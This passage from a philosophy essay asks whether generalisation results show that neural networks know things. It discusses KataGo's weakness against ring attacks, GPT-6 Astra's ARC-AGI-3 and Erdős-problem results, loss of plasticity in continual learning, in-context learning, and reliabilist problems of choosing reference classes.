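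KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional layers judge groups from local clues and therefore misjudge large rings. The transformer's losses count against this explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself may rarely explore such positions.

A design that combines convolutional and transformer layers did somewhat better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) trained such a network on a million human games. On 24 recorded games of the ring attack, the attack succeeded 23.91% of the time, compared with 70.44% against a network with only convolutional layers. Recognition of ladders, the capturing sequences that AlphaGo Zero learned late, rose from 59.15% to 80.01%. However, Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed set of attacks is easy,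 so an attacker trained against the new design would be a harder test.

KataGo adopted a transformer design in 2026. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Better play in ordinary positions is little reason to think the ring weakness has gone, since KataGo was already far stronger than any human when Wang and colleagues found it.

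According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a July 2026 series with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Because of the handicap, the win does not show that he is KataGo's equal. Shin did not claim to be, and Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him as saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He lost the opening game after an unusual second move by KataGo made, in his words, a month of preparation useless. So human experts also suffer when play leaves the range they have practised, though Shin recovered to win the next two games. In the deciding game he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting.

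### What the attack does to the claim that KataGo knows Go

The ring attack shows that KataGo does not always know who is winning. A 99% estimate of its chance of winning just before a decisive loss is too inaccurate to count as knowledge. The attack is consistent with the more limited claim that KataGo knows how to play against opponents who play ordinary good Go.

A critic can say that this is too generous to KataGo, because judging whether a group can escape capture is among the most basic skills in Go. Someone who misjudges it whenever the group forms a ring seems not to have understood capture. Tseng and colleagues conclude that, even after training on many examples, the programs fail to represent a shape that amateurs easily learn. The repairs support the critic, since a network that had grasped the general rule should not need new training for each variant. But KataGo judges most other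 groups better than any human does, which would be very surprising if it had no grasp of capture at all.

There is also some evidence that the network detects the difference. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differ by a single stone, which closes a ring in one of them. In the 26th layer, a few groups of units responded very differently to the two positions. This shows that closing the ring changes the network's internal activity, but not that the network represents rings as rings.

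This detail matters for Nagel's account, on which AlphaZero knows the best move only if its choice would also be best in every position that the network groups with the current one. If KataGo's network grouped closed rings with similar open chains, even its correct judgements about open chains would not be safe, and so would not count as knowledge. The difference in the 26th layer is some reason to deny that the network groups them together.

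A related difficulty is that safety may depend on who the opponents are. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them, but anyone can learn the attack now that they have published their games. If safety depends on which opponents KataGo could easily meet, then KataGo lost some of its knowledge in 2022 although the program had not changed. It seems better to say that its knowledge already had limits and that Wang and colleagues discovered one of them.

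### Chollet's definition and the first ARC tests

KataGo's losses came in new cases of a game it had practised an enormous amount. To test whether a system has a generalised capacity to learn, researchers have to give it tasks it has not practised. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, thinks intelligence tests should measure this capacity. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks nobody prepared it for.

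On this definition, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. If one player reaches a certain standard after 50 games and another reaches it after 50,000, they are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent. AlphaGo Zero was very skilled but learned inefficiently, since it trained on millions of games.

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the first version, introduced in 2019, stayed below 20% until 2024, when the winner of a competition that limited computing power scored 55.5%. The second version combines several rules in one puzzle, and the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on it.

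*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) acknowledges that as AI companies train on more and more data aimed at a test with fixed puzzles, models can do well because they have practised that kind of puzzle. A rising score then measures preparation, which Chollet wanted to exclude.

### Games without instructions

The third version therefore replaces puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it by acting. Before the launch, the organisers tried the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and people could solve all of the games. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If the median is 40 actions and a model needs 80, the model loses credit even though it finishes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates this "action efficiency" with efficiency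 in learning.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, from the same month, inferred from earlier trials that even systems that scored well on static puzzles lacked humans' ability to learn autonomously. By September 2026, that conclusion was no longer safe. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, gives two sets of scores for the model on games that are not public. Each set used a different harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game.

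| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves Astra's earlier reasoning, in a form outsiders cannot read, and uses OpenAI's method of compressing long conversations. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies because it is the same for every model.

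With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing humans from AI, and admits that it did not. Astra also devised a shorthand for the games and used it in its notes. In one game, an entry meant that it should lengthen one coloured mechanism, retract another and then shorten the first.

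These numbers support the claim that Astra can learn new tasks efficiently, but they measure only how efficiently it uses experience within the game. The score does not count the great deal of earlier experience that both people and models bring to the first move. Because the games are hidden, Astra cannot use memorised solutions, but it could still benefit if its training included many similar games. Efficiency can also be measured in money. The standard run at maximum effort cost $26,098, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per attempted game, before small bonuses.

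*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. ARC Prize partly accepts this objection. It defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and does not claim that Astra has it. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most situations in which people learn. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can learn many small artificial worlds, but weaker evidence that it can learn to nurse a patient or run a shop.

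### The network or the whole system

The gap in scores between the two harnesses makes it unclear what has the capacity to learn. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points more than at maximum effort without the adapter. On this view, the score is due mainly to the software around the model.

TNW reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 7.8% on the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company achieved the increase in July by retaining that model's reasoning and compressing its long conversations. If the tripling applies to the 7.8%, the older model would have reached about 23% with much the same help that took Astra above 96%. So the harness makes a large difference, but TNW's headline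 goes too far, because the same kind of harness helps a better network far more.

The adapter adds no information about the games. It preserves reasoning that the network has already produced, which the standard harness discards unless Astra writes it down. A person who forgot every thought between moves, except what she had noted on a card, would also play much worse, and nobody would conclude that her memory had been doing her thinking. But the comparison also shows that the network alone is not the learner, because without some record of earlier moves it would process every turn as if it were the first.

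In another trial, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, another for combat, a third to predict the guards' patrols and a fourth to check those predictions against what happened. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the human testers had no such tools. Anyone who takes the scores as evidence of a generalised capacity to learn should therefore attribute that capacity to the combination of network, record and tools, as with AlphaGo Zero and its search.

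### Open problems in mathematics

A test made up of unsolved problems rules out what sceptics often suspect, that a model succeeds by recalling answers stored during training. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced such a test on 1 September in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It contains 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still open. The task, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), is to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

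Checking the proof also rules out success by lucky guessing. Someone who guesses whether a conjecture is true will be right about half the time, but will not produce a proof that passes the checker by guessing.

Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68 and four other models solved none. Astra disproved one conjecture by finding a counterexample, which took 15 hours and $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. It solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets. All attempts together cost over $220,000.

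Astra's successes were fairly repeatable. It solved both original problems in every attempt (six for one, four for the other). It solved a third problem in two of four attempts, and a fourth and fifth in one of three attempts each. It tried most of the remaining problems two to five times without success.

No proof of any of the conjectures was known in August 2026, and the models' training data ended earlier, so Astra cannot have retrieved the proofs from memory. It may have retrieved the methods, and it had algebra software and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. But mathematicians also build new proofs from known methods and consult the literature, so this is no reason to call the result memorisation.

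A system can get a low score for several reasons. For example, it may find the right idea but fail to write the proof in Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another of Erdős's problems, and the ordinary proof took 18 pages. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Later models may train on these solutions, so the problem set will gradually become less useful for testing anything beyond memory unless researchers remove the solved problems from it.

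However, this is doubtful evidence that Astra can learn new kinds of task. It was trained on a great deal of mathematics, so an unsolved conjecture is arguably a very hard new case in a familiar field. The results are therefore stronger evidence about generalisation within mathematics than about learning in general. The ARC games are much easier, but they test more directly whether a system can learn an unfamiliar task.

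### Networks that lose the ability to learn

In the ARC games and the Erdős problems, the weights stay fixed. A natural way to give a network a lasting capacity to learn is to keep training it as new tasks arrive. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that standard training methods do not give a network this capacity.

The main experiment used pairs of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, which yield about half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. A network was trained on one pair, tested on new pictures of the same two categories, and then trained on the next pair. The tasks do not get harder on average, so a falling score means the network is getting worse at learning. On early tasks it classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task its performance was about the same as or worse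 than that of a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

The network that Dohare and colleagues tested had become bad at learning new tasks. This differs from forgetting, as when DeepMind's Deep Q-Network lost its skill at one Atari game while learning another. Dohare and colleagues did not test whether their network could still do the old tasks.

A simulated four-legged robot showed the same decline. Its controller learned to walk forwards through rewards, and Dohare and colleagues changed the floor's friction every two million steps. After the first change, performance kept getting worse. Even with constant friction, the robot's performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every trial.

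Part of the cause is that many units stop responding. A common type of unit outputs the larger of 0 and a weighted sum. Suppose that after training, one such unit computes max(0, 2x − 10), and x never exceeds 4. The unit then always outputs 0. Changing the weight from 2 to 2.01 would not change the output or the loss, so training by small improvements leaves the unit as it is. As more units get stuck at 0, the network has fewer units to learn with.

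Dohare and colleagues' remedy, "continual backpropagation", resets a tiny share of the least-used units to new random values at each step. With it, networks kept their ability to learn for as long as the experiments lasted. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases, but several popular techniques made the failure worse, including randomly switching off units, as DeepFace did. The failure therefore comes from common training methods rather than from neural networks as such.

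The experiments used fairly small networks because thousands of training runs with a large language model would be far too expensive. Dohare and colleagues note that when a lot of new data arrives for a language model, the usual strategy is to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data combined.

Researchers have tried to update language models without this expense. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite a passage as notes and then trained it on the notes. It later answered 47.0% of questions about the material correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as updates accumulated, it lost some of what it had learned from earlier passages. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) changed only the few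 memory entries most specific to the new facts. The model's score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 89% when training could change all the weights.

These methods are useful for adding facts to a model, but a generalised capacity to learn also requires acquiring new skills, and a system gains little if learning one fact makes it lose another. For now, the best evidence that language models can acquire unfamiliar skills comes from learning that doesn't change their weights.

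### Learning within a prompt

Goldstein and Levinstein hold that a language model learns "in context" when examples in its prompt help it with a new case. Whether this counts as learning depends partly on how the model uses the examples.

Suppose a prompt contains two examples, in which 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, and then asks what goes with 3. An ordinary program could learn this with a single weight w and the prediction wx. If w starts at 0, one step of training with a learning rate of 0.2 gives

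w = 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2

so the prediction for 3 is 6. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, contains "attention" layers, through which one part of the text affects the processing of another. In a simplified form, such a layer multiplies each example's answer by the similarity between its input and the new input, and adds up the results:

0.2 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 6

The two calculations must give the same result, because they multiply and add the same numbers in a different order. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) pointed this out in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, and found that small simplified transformers trained on such tasks behave in much this way. Large language models are more complicated, but the example proves that a network with fixed weights can carry out the equivalent of a training step.

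Those who deny that this is learning can appeal to the usual technical definition. Dohare and colleagues define learning in networks as changing the strengths of their connections, so nothing that happens within a prompt counts. The definition also marks a real difference. After the training step, w stays at 2, but the attention layer produces its answer without changing anything in the network, so the next user will have to supply the examples again.

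They can also argue that the examples in a prompt often teach the model nothing new. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the examples' correct labels with random ones and found that accuracy on many classification tasks fell only slightly. It seems that in those tasks the model already had the skill, and that the examples mainly showed it which task to perform and what form the answer should take.

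The ARC games are harder to explain in this way, because a player cannot select the right rules from memory if nobody has published the game. Astra had to find out what each control did by trying it. The rules may combine familiar elements, such as mazes and moving guards, but people also learn new games by combining elements they know. ARC Prize describes the action count as a measure of how efficiently Astra learned to solve each game. If a person started a session not knowing a game's rules and finished it playing better than a typical player, we would say that she had learned the game, even if we knew nothing about changes in her brain.

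This would still be true if she forgot the game overnight. So the temporary nature of learning within a prompt is not a good reason to deny that it is learning, though it is a good reason to deny that the network has gained a lasting competence. During the game, the record of notes and earlier reasoning changes while the weights stay the same. If engineers delete the record, the system loses the competence, but if they save it and supply it the next day, the system can continue where it stopped.

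## Whether results on generalisation can settle if networks know

KataGo's losses to the ring attack and Astra's scores in unfamiliar games show how two systems behave. Drawing a conclusion about knowledge from that behaviour requires a further step, and people disagree about whether anyone can justify it.

### Yes, no and in part

Those who think test results can settle the matter argue that a generalised capacity to learn is a disposition, like solubility. Chemists find out whether a substance is soluble by putting it in water, and no philosophical question remains. A capacity to learn consists in how a system would cope with new tasks, so researchers can test for it by setting some. We already judge people this way. A driving examiner spends less than an hour with a candidate and concludes that she knows how to drive. If a network passes an equally good test, it seems unfair to demand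 more of it. Grote, Genin and Sullivan (2024) observe in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that reliability is becoming the central issue in the epistemology of machine learning, and statisticians know how to measure reliability.

This is right about the capacity, but the positive version of the argument from agency also assumes that having the capacity is enough for knowledge, and no test of the capacity can show that. The driving examiner also relies on more than the test. She knows from long experience with human drivers that people who can turn and park on one street can nearly always do so on another. She would learn much less from giving the same test to a network, which might have trained on the test route.

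Those who give the opposite answer hold that knowledge and agency are not properties of performance. Ned Block's imaginary look-up machine answers exactly as an intelligent speaker would, so the two would get the same score on any question-and-answer test, however long and difficult. If the speaker knows things and the machine doesn't, no score on such a test entails knowledge. Someone who shares Jaeger's view of agency can add that winning more games will not give a program needs of its own.

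No score entails that a network knows something, but we don't require entailment from evidence elsewhere. A high blood sugar reading does not entail that a patient has diabetes, since the laboratory may have mixed up two samples, yet it is good evidence given what doctors know about the disease. Researchers can also examine the inside of a system, which is how they found the rule in the network that learned modular addition and how they would find the table in Block's machine. Some results do settle that a model lacks knowledge. For example, if a model's considered answer is that Lyon is the capital of France, it does not know what the capital is.

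Even this refutation uses a premise that no test establishes, namely that knowledge requires truth. We hardly notice it because almost everyone accepts it. This suggests a third answer, on which results can refute an attribution of knowledge or support one, but only together with a bridging principle, a premise that links the measured result to the conclusion. An argument in favour of know-how would look like this:

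1. The system achieves result R at task F.
2. Any system that achieves R at F probably knows how to do F.
3. So the system probably knows how to do F.

Researchers can establish the first line but not the second, which philosophers have to defend. A refutation needs a principle that goes from knowledge to ability, such as "whoever knows how to play Go can defend a ring of stones". Such principles are usually easier to defend because they state only a necessary condition for knowledge. But they are not trivial, and Go players could reasonably disagree about this one.

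The third answer is the most plausible, because it explains why tests seem relevant without making them sufficient. But it is of little use if people can adjust the principle until it supports the verdict they already favoured. To prevent this, they would have to state the principle before they see the results. Even saying what the result of a test is, though, is surprisingly hard.

### A classifier at two hospitals

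Suppose a network examines chest X-rays for pneumonia. It is right about 98% of the patients at hospital A and 70% of those at hospital B. Someone proposes the principle that it knows how to recognise pneumonia if it is right at least 90% of the time. Its overall score depends on the share a of patients who come from hospital A:

score = 0.98a + 0.70(1 − a)

| Patients from A | Patients from B | Overall score |
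|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 98% |
| 90% | 10% | 95.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 84% |
| 10% | 90% | 72.8% |

The score reaches 90% when a is 0.20/0.28, or about 71%. On the proposed principle, the network knows how to recognise pneumonia as long as at least about 71% of the patients come from A. If a new bus route takes enough patients to B to bring the share from A below that level, the network stops knowing how to recognise pneumonia, although its weights and its classification of every X-ray are unchanged. Someone has to choose which distribution of patients to use, and collecting more X-rays won't settle that choice. The theorems of learning theory don't settle it either, because they take the distribution as given.

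One option is to use the actual mix of patients. A health service needs the resulting figure to predict how many mistakes the network will make. But if we use it to decide whether the network knows something, the answer depends partly on the bus route, and we can't apply it to a network that no hospital has installed yet.

It seems better to give up the single score and conclude that the network can recognise pneumonia in A's patients but not in B's. However, the 98% at A is an average too. Suppose 95% of A's patients are adults, for whom the network is right 99% of the time, and 5% are children, for whom it is right 79% of the time:

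0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 79% = 98%

The network now seems able to recognise pneumonia only in A's adults. These adults differ in age and in the scanner that took their X-rays, so we can keep dividing the X-rays until each group contains only one and each score is 100% or 0%.

Another option is to require a good score in every group that matters. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest scores that go into it, so if the network had scored 97% at B, its overall score would be between 97% and 98% for any mix of patients, and nobody would have to choose a mix. The weights matter only when some groups fall below the standard and others don't. This makes the problem much smaller, but somebody still has to decide which groups to list, because any network that makes mistakes would fail if one of the groups were the patients it gets wrong.

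Statisticians call a similar difficulty the reference class problem. A patient belongs to many classes, such as smokers and people over sixty, and her estimated risk depends on which class the statistician uses. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, argue that the problem gets easier when a system makes predictions about many people at once, because purely statistical tools can then keep it small. They do not think such tools can solve it for a single individual. If the two hospitals are a similar case, statistics may give considerable support to the claim that the network knows how to recognise pneumonia, but it will give less to the claim that the network knows that this patient has pneumonia.

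### The generality problem

This difficulty resembles the generality problem, which already arose for a language model's answers about capitals. Philosophers usually raise that problem against process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman 1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. The process that produces her belief belongs to several types at once. She is using her eyes, which is fairly reliable. She is also judging that a maple is near from an experience typical of maple leaves, which is much more reliable. And she is identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although here the obstruction is a pane of glass. The events in her brain happen only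 once, so only the types they belong to can be reliable or unreliable. There are countless such types, and the reliabilist has to explain which one determines whether her belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman point out that once reliabilists have picked a type of process, they must also specify the situations in which its success counts. The example of the two hospitals belongs mainly to this second problem, since the network carries out the same computation at both. Conee and Feldman address it with a rule borrowed from William Alston, on which a process must yield mostly truths over a wide range of situations "of the sort we typically encounter". The rule is sensible, but doctors at A and doctors at B typically encounter different patients. The two problems are also easy to convert into each other, since one can redescribe the process as "classifying X-rays from hospital A".

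Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution. It must be principled, it must give plausible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, and it must not covertly rely on some other standard, such as whether the believer has adequate evidence. They illustrate the first condition with a person who claims that "the suitable type" of horse wins races but identifies that type by looking at the winner. An engineer who calls hospital A the "intended" population after seeing the scores makes the same mistake. So testers should choose the population before the test, for reasons that don't depend on the score.

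They then reject common sense and science as obvious sources of the relevant type. Common-sense types are too broad, since a quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Scientific types are too numerous, because the same process is electrochemical, perceptual and visual. Engineers can specify exactly what a network computes, but this doesn't make the problem easier for networks than for people. The specification gives the same type at A and at B, so it doesn't determine which situations to choose.

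James Beebe has proposed a statistical solution, which takes account of the factors that affect how often the process succeeds. *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (2013) proves that this proposal either gives no definite answer or makes reliability equivalent to truth. The second result can happen if A's patients are divided until each group contains a single X-ray, because every correct verdict then comes from a "perfectly reliable" process, even if it was a lucky guess.

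Juan Comesaña instead classifies processes by the evidence the believer relies on. In *Is there a well-founded solution to the generality problem?*, Matheson (2015) replies that this fails to solve the problem and leads reliabilism to new wrong verdicts. Matheson prefers evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence. An evidentialist would not accept that any percentage is what justifies the network's verdict. The issue would then be whether the network has evidence or only an input.

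Another option is to let the context decide which range of patients is relevant. A doctor at A who asks whether the network can recognise pneumonia is asking about patients like hers, while a doctor at B is asking about different patients. Conee and Feldman deny that context can solve the problem for justified belief. The approach works fairly well for know-how, because both doctors can be right once each states the range she has in mind. It works less well for a particular verdict. If a patient of A has her X-ray taken at B, both doctors may ask whether the network knows that she has pneumonia, and it would be odd if the answer depended on which doctor was asking.

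Michael Bishop argues that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the generality problem. If he is right, the problem gives us no special reason to deny knowledge to networks, because Smith's knowledge of the maple would be equally doubtful. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disagrees and holds that the problem is specific to process reliabilism, though a few other problems are similar. Whoever is right, a bridging principle that starts from a score needs a choice of distribution, because the score depends on the distribution.

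Reliability may also justify the user's belief rather than the network's. *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (Durán, 2023) defends the view that reliable machine learning gives justification for believing its output. When a network diagnoses a patient, the person who believes the output is normally the doctor. A high score could therefore help to show that the doctor knows what is wrong with the patient, while leaving open whether the network knows anything.

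### Equal scores and equal competence

Even if the network were right 98% of the time at every hospital, as often as the best radiologists, it might not share their competence. Competence is an underlying ability, and performance is what someone does on a particular occasion. A competent radiologist who is tired can miss something obvious, and good performance can also occur without the competence it suggests. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, but he stopped tapping when he noticed small changes in the people watching him. A network could similarly pick out pneumonia by a mark that hospitals put on the X-rays of their sickest patients.

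In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) defines a functional concept proxy as something that is not a concept but plays the same causal roles as one in every task in some set T, though not in some task outside T. The definition is deliberately permissive. Boge thinks that even an automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person", but engineers put that proxy there, whereas deep networks can develop proxies by themselves.

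His main evidence comes from a study by Bau and colleagues (2018) of a network that generates pictures. They found units associated with trees, and the more of these units they set to zero, the fewer trees the pictures contained. In this task, the units therefore do what the concept of a tree does for a person drawing one. But other units produced greyish-violet smudges, and Boge argues that a person would probably never learn to associate beds with smudges. If smudges mean as much to the network as beds do, it is doubtful that anything has meaning for it, and correlations between patterns of pixels explain its pictures equally well.

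This argument is weaker than it looks. Bau and colleagues improved the pictures by switching off the units that caused such faults, which suggests that the smudges were a separable defect in how the network produced pictures rather than a sign that it associated smudges with what it depicted. The network is also old, and Boge himself expects it to become much more defensible to attribute concepts to systems that combine several kinds of input.

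On this definition, a proxy matches the concept on every task in T but fails on some task outside it. So equal scores on T can never show that a network has the concept, but a wider test could show that it doesn't. This counts against the view that no test can distinguish real from apparent knowledge. It also counts against concluding from success on a finite set of tasks that a network has the concept.

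Boge mentions a medical finding that suggests a better kind of test. When people with Alzheimer's disease lose a concept, they tend to fail with the same item in every task that needs it, such as naming it, sorting it or matching a word to its picture. Researchers could disable the units that a network seems to use for an object and check whether it then fails with that object in every task. If it did, that would be evidence that one competence underlies several performances, which separate high scores for naming and sorting could not provide.

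Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, reply to critics of their earlier article comparing deep networks with human vision. They distinguish controlled experiments, which vary one factor at a time, from studies that check how well a network predicts human behaviour or brain activity. The controlled experiments often find differences between networks and people, while the prediction studies often find similarities. We should expect this if the two systems agree for different reasons. Suppose people recognise cats mainly by shape and a network mainly by fur. Both will do well on ordinary photographs, which show both features, but they will give different answers for a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin.

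Networks with different designs and training goals also predict human responses about equally well, so a good prediction does not show that any of them works as people do. Bowers and colleagues contrast these networks with JIM, a 1992 model that recognises only simple line drawings and can't process photographs. JIM and its successors still explain why people are sensitive to the arrangement of an object's parts, which current networks fail to explain. Bowers and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that networks recognise objects as humans do.

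This evidence does not show that networks fail to recognise objects. Bowers and colleagues are discussing networks as models of human vision, and they explicitly say they do not want researchers to abandon networks even for that purpose. An octopus sees very differently from a person and may still know where the crab is. Their evidence undermines the argument from analogy that a network must know because it scores as well as a person who knows. That argument assumes that similar scores have similar causes. A bridging principle should therefore require controlled variations and evidence about the mechanism, which "human-level" accuracy does not provide.

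### Freeborn's model of understanding

Votsis's *Knowledge and Truth in Machine Learning* describes two ways to interpret an accurate scientific model built by deep learning. On the first, the model is a stopgap that gives useful answers but no knowledge of the world. On the second, it must have captured some of the world's structure, since its outputs agree with independent measurements. Engineers can sometimes delete 80 to 90% of a network without losing accuracy, but even this fits both interpretations. The deletion may merely save computing power, or it may indicate that the simpler model is closer to the truth.

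In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) tries to make the second interpretation precise. He thinks the dispute about memorisation is a "proxy battle", in which people argue about whether networks memorise because they want to know whether networks understand, but have no agreed account of understanding. He describes the dispute about interpolation, or success within the range of the training data, in the same way. Gary Marcus used only even numbers to train a network to return whatever number it received. It succeeded with nearby even numbers and failed with odd ones, which looked like mere interpolation. Other researchers define the range geometrically, as the smallest convex region that contains all the training data. When each input consists of a hundred or more numbers, a new input almost never falls inside this region, so nearly every success counts as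 going beyond the data. More experiments will not resolve this kind of disagreement about what counts as interpolation.

Freeborn proposes that a system understands a property p of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. It contains an internal model that is adequate for its purpose.
2. The model tracks p without memorising it.
3. Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target.
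4. The system can use the model to derive p, at least approximately.

His bridge principles connect a model with what it is about. They include the rule that turns a square on a game board into a symbol the network can process, and the rule that turns the network's output back into a move. The bridging principles discussed so far are different because they connect a score with a verdict about knowledge.

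To find out whether a system has merely memorised, Freeborn suggests changing features that have no bearing on p. If π is such a change and ω is a situation, the system's predictions should satisfy

prediction(ω) ≈ prediction(π(ω))

A system understands more if it can withstand more kinds of irrelevant change. For instance, a new scanner doesn't affect whether a patient has pneumonia, so it shouldn't affect the network's diagnosis.

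His most persuasive example is Li and colleagues' Othello network, which was never given the board position. To test whether the network represented it anyway, they trained a second program, a probe, to work out the position from the network's internal activity. For a network trained on artificial games, the probe was right about roughly 98% of the squares. This shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the network uses it. So they altered the activity to match a different position, and the predicted moves shifted towards those legal in the new position. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, which memorised games would not explain.

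Another example is less convincing. Freeborn trained a network on the values that a formula assigns to points in space, where the points with the value zero form a doughnut-shaped surface. The network learned a function that gives the same shape, and Freeborn credits it with understanding that the surface has one hole. But a separate program extracts the surface and counts the holes. Freeborn treats this program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. If it is only a tool, the system doesn't derive the number of holes and so doesn't meet the fourth condition.

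The four conditions provide a bridging principle for systematic understanding, a notion that Freeborn introduces himself. He does not claim to analyse the ordinary concept of understanding, and his notion is even further from knowledge. Knowledge requires truth, but on his account Kepler understood the orbits of the planets better than Tycho Brahe did, even though Kepler's ellipses are only approximately right. Freeborn also uses "agent" for anything that contains a suitable model, including an organisation, so his account will not persuade someone who thinks that only agents in a richer sense can know.

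The choice between hospitals also arises for Freeborn, who accepts that what counts as an irrelevant change depends on our interests. The classifier does badly if the move from A to B is an irrelevant change, and it may do well if B's patients are outside its intended domain. But he thinks understanding comes in degrees, so we can record which changes the network withstands without choosing a single range. He expects networks usually to have "fractured" understanding, in which they capture real regularities but only as a patchwork. Language models that add numbers by many overlapping rules of thumb are an example. The description also fits KataGo, which plays excellently but has trouble with rings.

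### Two candidate bridging principles

The most promising principle is about know-how. A system knows how to do something within a stated range if it succeeds throughout that range, including in cases chosen to make it fail, and does not do so merely by looking up stored answers.

The following results would together be enough for the X-ray network. Radiologists who have not seen any scores list the hospitals, ages and scanners that matter and set a standard of, say, 95%, which the network meets in every group. A second team then spends months searching for a kind of X-ray that radiologists find easy but the network gets wrong, and finds none. Finally, experiments on the network's insides show that its verdicts depend on the lungs and not on marks at the edge of the picture. The small network that learned addition modulo 113 already comes close to satisfying the principle. Researchers can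 check every possible sum, and if all the answers are right, the network scores 100% on any distribution of sums.

A pocket calculator also satisfies this principle, since it adds correctly without a table of all possible sums. Some people will accept that it knows how to add. Others will require that the competence be learned, which excludes the calculator but also a spider building its first web. Kasirzadeh and McGeer could object that a skill must keep adapting, and a frozen network's abilities don't. Intellectualists will ask which fact about recognising pneumonia the network knows. Goddu and colleagues and Jaeger will reject the principle whatever the results, because they hold that the network does nothing on its own behalf.

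A principle about knowing facts has to be stricter. A system knows that p if p is true, it learned p from sources that could not easily have been wrong, it uses p in new inferences, and it would give up p in response to good evidence but not mere insistence.

To test whether a language model knows that Paris is the capital of France, researchers would first check that its training texts on capitals were accurate and independent of one another. They would then give it problems that require the fact in combinations absent from those texts, such as planning a trip for an invented official who has to visit three ministries. Disabling the internal state that seems to carry the fact should make the model's direct answers, inferences and plans fail together. The model should change its answer if shown a credible official notice that the government had moved to Lyon, but not if a user merely repeated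 "Lyon". Passing all these tests would support saying that the model knows this one fact, even if it did badly on minor treaties. Researchers would still have to choose which alternatives to consider, because whether a source could easily have been wrong depends on that choice.

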